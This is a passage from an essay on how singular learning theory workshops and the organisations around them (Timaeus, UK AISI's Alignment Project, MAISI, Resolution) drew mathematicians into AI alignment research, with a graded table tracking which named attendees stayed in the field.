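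Universities have begun to teach the subject too. In autumn 2026, Yevgeny Liokumovich taught a graduate course for up to 60 students at the Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto. The *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* covers gradient descent, Bayesian learning and phase transitions in one of its twelve weeks, and lists Iliad's curriculum as suggested reading. Each student is supposed to finish with a viable research project. Timaeus had once planned a similar course for Melbourne.

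### The Alignment Project's learning theory call

Most mathematicians with permanent posts need money for students and time more than another course. In summer 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund offering up to £1 million per project, with learning theory among its research areas. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* argues for including it on the grounds that alignment can fail because learning fails, as when a model does well on its training loss but acts unsafely in a new setting. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues had opened their position paper with the same concern.

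Geoffrey Irving (2025) advertised the institute's London conference in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a post in the online forum for Lean, a program that mathematicians use to check proofs by computer. He wanted more experts in complexity theory and learning dynamics to work on safety, including people who had never done so, and gave Timaeus's "algebraic geometry work" as an example. The conference ended on 31 October, three days before the Sydney period began. In the second week at Sydney, Lau, who had taken a leading part in the learning theory call, answered questions about the field.

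A government body wanted this kind of research, which is a sign of recognition. The recognition was not fully independent, because Lau wrote his doctoral thesis with Murfet and the institute also funded Timaeus.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Contributions from partners, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, brought the fund to £27 million. Each shortlisted applicant could work on the full proposal with an assigned research sponsor, which helps mathematicians who have a good technique but don't know what would make it useful for safety.

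Unlike an event, a grant like this lets professors stay at their own university, hire a doctoral student or two and work on alignment for years. It also requires more at the start, because applicants need a research plan before they are paid for the time to develop one. The institute has closed applications and thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so anyone who first heard of the Alignment Project at the Sydney talks would have had to wait for another round. Mathematicians in Britain and elsewhere have had other chances at funding, such as the 15 exploratory projects, with budgets of up to £500,000, in ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*.

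### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

In September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who had won the Fields Medal that July, founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) with Critch. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that MAISI would bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with the people who build the most advanced AI models. The first semester is due to start in January 2027. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, provided the first $10 million, about seventy times what Timaeus started with.

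Tsimerman came to the subject separately. He had watched AI with growing concern for a decade, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone. After the medal he announced that he would join OpenAI. Jackson wrote in *„Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit“* that Tsimerman instead founded MAISI, which will work with OpenAI and other AI companies. None of these accounts mentions SLT or any of the workshops, although Critch had been at ODYSSEY.

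He wants mathematicians involved because of their temperament. Nobody yet has the right ideas for building a safe superintelligence, he told Be Giant, and mathematicians are comfortable working on problems they don't know the answers to. That reasoning applies equally to geometers and combinatorialists, and it doesn't commit the institute to any theory. MAISI plans to teach newcomers the existing theories through seminars, working groups and guest lectures, as a university department would. It will publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review would take too long. Tsimerman says the institute isn't interested in credit and would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem first.

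A mathematician with a Fields Medal can give up credit more easily than a younger one, who may have little to show a hiring committee after a semester spent on blog posts. That is perhaps one reason for inviting faculty. Unlike the summit, MAISI offers them several months away from teaching, among colleagues from their own discipline and close to the companies whose systems they hope to make safe. The difficult part may come in the summer of 2027, when up to 30 professors return to departments that hired them for other work.

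## Which mathematicians stayed, and where they work now

Nobody published a list of the mathematicians who attended the 2023 workshops. To find out which of them stayed, one has to start with the few names the organisers made public and look for those people in later records. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute will know which professors it brings to California in 2027, so someone will be able to check later what became of them.

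### Who is in the count

The organisers of *Singularities against the Singularity* advertised five speakers for Berkeley. Watanabe, who gave the keynote, and Carroll, who lists a summit talk of his own in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, bring the total to seven. The Amsterdam programme adds Zach Furman, Louis Jaburi, Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Stan van Wingerden. The Oxford organisers published no names.

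The original version of *Announcing Timaeus* named 13 collaborators, and a later copy adds Rumi Salazar, an independent AI safety researcher. Ten of these 14 had not already spoken in Berkeley or Amsterdam, bringing the full list to 21 people.

Fifteen of them count as mathematicians if the word covers statisticians, mathematical physicists and students, though two of the fifteen are judgement calls. Jaburi taught the session on analytic geometry in Amsterdam, but the organisers didn't give his discipline. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts wrote his master's thesis with Murfet and by October 2023 was working in an AI safety laboratory. The other six on the list are two physicists, a neuroscientist and three AI safety researchers whose training the founders didn't mention.

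Each mathematician gets one of three grades:

- Full-time: a documented full-time job in AI alignment or safety.
- Academic: published work or a talk on SLT or alignment since January 2025, and a last documented post at a university.
- No trace: neither of these in the records behind the count, which are mainly papers, staff pages, conference programmes and the announcements of Timaeus and its successor.

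A single talk is enough for the "academic" grade, which also includes people who may have changed jobs since their last documented post.

| Person | Discipline on entry | Tie to SLT or Murfet before the summit | Latest record | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Murfet | Algebraic geometer | Led the Melbourne group | Founding team of Resolution, June 2026 | Full-time |
| Edmund Lau | Doctoral student, Melbourne | Murfet's student | Researcher at UK AISI, November 2025 | Full-time |
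| Liam Carroll | Master's in mathematics | Murfet's student | Researcher at the Gradient Institute; talk in Sydney, December 2025 | Full-time |
| Susan Wei | Statistician, Melbourne | Published with Murfet | Co-organised the Sydney period, late 2025 | Academic |
| Simon Pepin Lehalleur | Geometer, postdoc in Amsterdam | None documented | Two talks in Sydney, December 2025 | Academic |
| Will Troiani | Doctoral student, Melbourne | Murfet's circle | Talk in Sydney, November 2025 | Academic |
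| Rohan Hitchcock | Doctoral student, Melbourne | Murfet's circle | Talk in Sydney, December 2025 | Academic |
| Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | Research assistant in AI safety | Murfet's student | Work on reinforcement learning, presented December 2025 | Academic |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | Doctoral student, background in mathematics | Wrote to Murfet about alignment | Iliad's course materials, 2026 | Academic |
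| Sumio Watanabe | Mathematician, Tokyo | Founded SLT | Review of the field, 2024 | No trace |
| Shaowei Lin | Doctorate with Sturmfels | Thesis on SLT, 2011 | Announced the summit, 2023 | No trace |
| Calin Lazaroiu | Mathematical physicist | None documented | Listed as a collaborator, 2023 | No trace |
| Louis Jaburi | Not stated; taught geometry | None documented | Talk in Amsterdam, 2023 | No trace |
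| Zhongtian Chen | Doctoral student, Melbourne | Murfet's circle | Study of the toy model, 2023 | No trace |
| Ben Gerraty | Doctoral student, Melbourne | Murfet's circle | Listed as a collaborator, 2023 | No trace |

Gietelink Oldenziel stays in the academic group, although he probably belongs in the full-time group. He was on the core team of Timaeus and later helped write Iliad's course, but co-writing a course doesn't prove that someone works on alignment full-time.

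| Grade | Earlier tie | No earlier tie documented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Academic | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| No trace | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 3 | 15 |

At least nine of the fifteen were still involved at some point after January 2025, and eight of those nine had known the theory or Murfet before the first event.

### What the count can miss

Nine is a minimum. The organisers say about 40 people came to Berkeley in person, and some 30 of them aren't named in any public list. The people who stayed at Wytham Abbey for the week-long Oxford conference in November are missing altogether. *Apply now for the DevInterp 2023 Fall Summit* (2023) said applicants didn't need to have been in Berkeley, so the Oxford conference may have had more newcomers than the Berkeley summit.

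If three unnamed mathematicians from these events had moved into alignment, the total would rise from nine to twelve, which would make little difference to the general picture of who stayed. But the number who stayed without an earlier tie would rise from one to four. That number is the most important for judging the workshops, and it is also the least certain.

Someone listed under "no trace" may still be interested in the theory. The group includes Watanabe, who founded it and surely hasn't abandoned it. Doctoral students take years to publish, and people who join a company may not publish at all.

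The records are also more likely to include people close to Murfet. Two records are enough to identify all nine stayers: the February 2025 position paper by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, which Murfet co-wrote, and the Sydney programme from the end of that year, which he co-organised. It would be easier to miss a geometer who heard about alignment in Oxford, went home to Madrid and now works on a different theory of it than a student of Murfet's who gave one talk in Sydney. Some of the eight-to-one imbalance may therefore come from where the names were found.

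Some affiliations may also be out of date, because only two of the nine have a record from 2026. Even a dated affiliation can be wrong. For example, the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute listed Murfet under the University of Melbourne in November 2025, months after he had left. He may have kept an honorary title there, or someone may have copied an old biography.

### Murfet leaves the university

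Murfet turned to alignment while he still had tenure, a research group and doctoral students in Melbourne. By mid-2023 he had outlined how SLT might help with alignment, and in his 2024 interview with Filan on AXRP he said that alignment motivated most of his research. In early 2025 he "left academia to direct research at Timaeus on AI safety", as he put it in his biography for MATS.

Moving in two steps made sense because Murfet, as a tenured mathematician, could choose his own problems and find out whether the research worked before giving anything up. By 2024 he thought much of his speculative proposal had held up, at least the part about development in stages. When he resigned, he had seen about a year and a half of results from the agenda he had proposed.

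The risk was still considerable, since Timaeus had been short of money only a year earlier. Murfet could keep supervising people there, as he had in Melbourne, but he gave up the security of a university post and probably couldn't easily get it back.

His move is the best evidence that established scientists would take up AI safety, as the founders hoped in 2023. He is the only senior academic on the list who is documented as having left a university to work on alignment full-time, and he was one of the four people who had written the agenda. Lau and Carroll, the other two in the full-time group, were at the start of their careers.

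Murfet's move also shows how long such a change can take. He already knew SLT, had thought about alignment and had helped to plan Timaeus, yet he didn't leave the university until about 20 months after the summit. A geometer who first heard of the theory in Berkeley would have needed to learn both it and the alignment literature, find a problem and perhaps see a doctoral student through to a degree. The end of 2026 is therefore fairly early to count how many people like that have moved.

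### What kept the others

After his master's thesis, Carroll lived on grants, first for writing about SLT and then from Lightspeed Grants, which supported his independent research. He co-wrote papers on how small transformers develop in stages. He now works at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, in a job that Timaeus has helped fund. According to his staff page, he is building SLT-based tools for checking that AI systems are safe. In Sydney he spoke about how the mathematics of psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities, applies to evaluating AI systems.

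He had funding to continue at each stage, and so did Lau, who went from a doctorate with Murfet to a government institute. Neither of them could probably have stayed without it, however much they enjoyed the summit.

Wei, by contrast, has added alignment to her existing research programme instead of leaving that programme. She co-wrote the alignment position paper and helped run six weeks on AI safety, but her own talk in Sydney was about a statistical use of transformers. A transformer trained on suitable data can behave like a Bayesian predictor. Although it contains no explicit posterior, a statistician can find out how uncertain it is by having it generate many possible continuations of a dataset. That uncertainty might interest a safety researcher, but it would also interest someone analysing a clinical trial.

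Troiani and Hitchcock have stayed closer to theory. Troiani's research on computer programs and singularities grew out of linear logic, which Murfet worked on before he turned to machine learning. Hitchcock studies how samplers explore the parameter space around a network. Both are continuing work that began in Melbourne, and a supervisor influences a doctoral student's subject far more than a conference does.

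### Pepin Lehalleur and other possible newcomers

Of the nine mathematicians, only Pepin Lehalleur has no documented tie to SLT or Murfet from before the summit. In 2024 Murfet described him as a friend and an algebraic geometer who had "become SLT-pilled, maybe" and was looking into many geometric questions in SLT.

One of these questions shows why the subject might hold a geometer's attention. It concerns the multiplicity m in deep linear networks, which Aoyagi worked out along with the learning coefficient λ. Suppose that every layer is ten units wide and that the correct output is always zero. For networks of one to ten matrices, m is then

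1, 1, 3, 5, 1, 9, 13, 13, 9, 1

Murfet described the multiplicity m as bouncing up and down as the network gets deeper, with the bounces getting bigger. This affects the free energy through the term −(m − 1) log log n. With seven matrices, λ is 29 and m is 13. At a million data points, λ log n is about 401, and the multiplicity term lowers the complexity penalty to about 369. Murfet said that he didn't know what the bouncing means, and that Pepin Lehalleur wanted to understand it geometrically.

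Working on this problem doesn't require a view about AI risk. But in February 2025 Pepin Lehalleur was first author of a paper arguing for a particular approach to alignment, so his interest had extended beyond the geometry. He is the clearest example of a mathematician from outside Murfet's circle who came to SLT and then contributed to alignment.

It is much less clear that an event brought him in. He was already teaching the theory in Amsterdam, so he didn't learn it at the event. He could have discovered it through the Berkeley lectures, a colleague, or reading Watanabe, but he doesn't seem to have said publicly which.

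Lazaroiu and Jaburi are the other two with no documented earlier tie. Neither appears in the later records, and nobody has said how they came to the subject.

Chris Elliott is not on the 2023 lists, but in Sydney in December 2025 he presented the extension of SLT to reinforcement learning, which he had worked on with Murfet, Lau, Farrugia-Roberts and two others associated with Timaeus. If he came to the theory after 2023, the count should include people like him. But he first appears publicly in this history as a speaker with finished experiments, so he must have joined before then, some other way.

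The count also omits Dmitry Vaintrob, because he took part in the Melbourne hackathon, which had no speakers' list. He kept thinking about the theory after that weekend and became one of its most careful critics, which has probably helped the research.

### From Timaeus to Resolution

By April 2026, Timaeus had about 20 people in Berkeley, Melbourne, London and elsewhere, up from six in early 2024 (Timaeus, 2026). It was advertising for three research scientists and an engineer. One of the scientist roles was for a theorist, preferably with a doctorate in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science. Applicants didn't need to know SLT in depth. Existing staff came from fields as different as algebraic geometry and optimisation theory.

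The notice also mentioned a new Research Fellows Program for tenured faculty and other senior researchers, who could contribute while keeping their academic posts. Timaeus took two and a half years to offer this arrangement, which addressed the main objection a professor might have had in 2023.

By then, AI assistants were already doing theoretical calculations, running experiments and writing code for researchers at Timaeus. The bottleneck had become checking this work and deciding what the assistants should do next. The team compared this to supervising graduate students, so supervision experience would also help an applicant stand out. In 2023 it was unclear how much of an established mathematician's experience would transfer to alignment. Supervision experience seems to transfer rather well, provided the mathematician knows the subject well enough to notice when a plausible result is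 wrong.

Two months later, people from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute launched a much larger nonprofit. They first called it Sequent, after a basic expression in formal logic, but then learned that a former colleague had started a company with the same name about a month earlier. After two weeks they renamed it Resolution, as *We're changing our name* explains. The new name refers to a method of proof and to the resolution of singularities, part of the geometry that brought Murfet to statistics.

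Resolution's launch post named seven founders. Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from the institute, where Irving had been chief scientist. The founders wanted the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and hoped to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. They planned to work mostly in person in Berkeley, with others in London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

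### Why they merged

The founders' scientific reason was that each group had part of what the other needed. Research based on SLT might show when to intervene in a network's training, but it can't determine what behaviour to aim for. Irving's field, scalable oversight, could help with that. But training may not reach the safe outcome that a theorem about an oversight method describes. For example, a debate between two AI systems might have an honest equilibrium that gradient descent never finds. Learning theory could help show which equilibria training can reach.

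They also wanted to exchange ideas faster. If separate organisations compare notes every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they have about six chances to learn from each other. People in the same building can have that many in a week. A mathematician who expects superintelligence to take decades would find this argument much less convincing.

The remaining reasons were practical. AI companies may refuse to give their newest models to an outside group that can't keep them secure, and security is expensive for a small nonprofit. Large-scale automation also needs a lot of computing power. One large organisation can spread these costs across its teams and is easier for a big funder to support. To keep some of the independence of small teams, the founders planned to give each research director wide control over whom to hire and which problems to work on.

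They thought theory was especially suited to automation because proofs offer a second way, besides experiments, to catch false progress. They cited the recent disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, as a sign that AI systems could now do research mathematics. Murfet had found it hard to continue with pure mathematics because he expected machines to do the work soon. He is now trying to use those machines for alignment at Resolution.

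### The money and the hiring

In July 2026 the founders announced a $160 million commitment from Coefficient Giving in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of this, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. The full amount is more than a thousand times the grant on which Timaeus started. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026).

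By August, Resolution had merged with Timaeus and found an office, and it was approaching 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Timaeus alone had about 20 people in April, so much of this staff probably came from combining two existing teams under a new name. A job notice on the Effective Altruism website gives a target of more than 60 staff in six months, which is much faster growth than the plan in June.

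It's unclear how many of these jobs will suit mathematicians who are new to alignment. In June the founders wrote that they expected to hire experienced researchers and did "not currently plan to recruit or develop" people early enough in their careers to need substantial mentoring. They admitted that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers, and asked how the field could create posts for them.

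The statement doesn't rule out a professor of geometry, who isn't early in a research career. But Murfet's history suggests that a senior mathematician may need a lot of guidance on alignment, even if they need none on mathematics. The restriction most clearly affects doctoral students and recent graduates. Carroll and Lau were at that stage when they joined the field, and both stayed.

One part of the organisation has already softened the policy. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen announced a group that plans to take interns and junior researchers later. Its members are Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, and it continues a tradition of research on idealised agents and how they reason. Garrabrant, whose theorems had made sense to Murfet early on, now works for the same organisation as Murfet.

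A mathematician who joins Resolution doesn't have to accept the founders' whole plan. Gillen thinks most AI safety research, including his team's, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race to build it. He had also worried that focusing on automated research might lead Resolution to improve AI capabilities, though his best guess is that it won't.

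### What became of the events

In January 2026 Timaeus's events page still listed ODYSSEY and the Sydney period, both from 2025. There seems to be no public announcement of a later event under the Timaeus name, and Resolution's news since the merger has been about money, staff and research teams. There also seems to be no public statement on whether the fellowship for tenured faculty survived. The fellowship would fit awkwardly with the June plan, in which close collaboration in one building was a main reason for merging.

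The founders said they would focus on in-house research and were talking to organisations that concentrate on bringing people into the field. Resolution has a small budget for grants to others, which could in principle pay for workshops. Mathematicians can still enter the field through the conferences and courses Iliad already runs, but they have lost an organiser that also had research problems in SLT to give them.

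### Did the events cause any of this?

At least nine mathematicians connected with the workshops or with Timaeus were still active later, which is some evidence that the workshops drew mathematicians into alignment. This evidence is much weaker because Murfet, Gietelink Oldenziel, Farrugia-Roberts and Carroll were all working on alignment, or writing for people who did, before anyone met in Berkeley. They helped make the events happen, or came because they were already interested.

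The other four with earlier ties, Wei, Lau, Hitchcock and Troiani, are harder to classify. They knew SLT or Murfet before the summit, but they might not have gone on to contribute to alignment without it. None of them has documented alignment work from before June 2023, and all four later took part in an AI safety programme, so their direction changed or at least widened.

Either the summit or Murfet could have done so. Murfet supervised Lau, published with Wei, and led the group the other two belonged to. When the head of a small group changes its purpose, the members usually hear about it at the weekly seminar. Murfet's influence seems the more likely explanation because it involved years of regular contact, compared with two weeks at the summit, but the records aren't enough to establish which it was.

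Speakers are also a poor guide to what an event does for its audience, because organisers choose people who are already committed. Only two ordinary participants in Berkeley have left detailed public accounts. Filan enjoyed the lectures and went back to his podcast, and Joar Skalse wrote the best-known criticism of the theory. We can't infer much from these two about the thirty or so people who wrote nothing.

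Comparing mathematicians before and after 2023 wouldn't show the workshops' effect either, because AI systems improved greatly in the same years. Murfet's argument about the value of his work became easier to believe with each new model. As far as public accounts show, Jacob Tsimerman came to AI safety without any of these workshops, and some of the people in Berkeley and Oxford might have done the same.

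The events may have had a larger effect indirectly, by helping to create jobs that kept mathematicians in the field. The summit gave the founders of Timaeus something to show donors, and probably helped them start sooner. Timaeus later employed Murfet and helped to pay for Carroll's post. If the summit deserves some of the credit for Timaeus, it also deserves a smaller share for those two careers.

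No mathematician is documented by name as having first encountered singular learning theory at one of the events and then stayed. Pepin Lehalleur comes closest, so an event might have directly recruited at most one of the mathematicians in the count.

If the organisers of the Oxford conference still have their lists of attendees and late applicants, someone could compare where the mathematicians on each list work now. The conference filled up, and some people who applied too late didn't get a place. They were interested enough to fill in the same form as those who spent the week at Wytham Abbey, but they may have been less keen or less well connected, so the comparison wouldn't be perfect. It would take a few days, and we would learn more from it than from any list of speakers.
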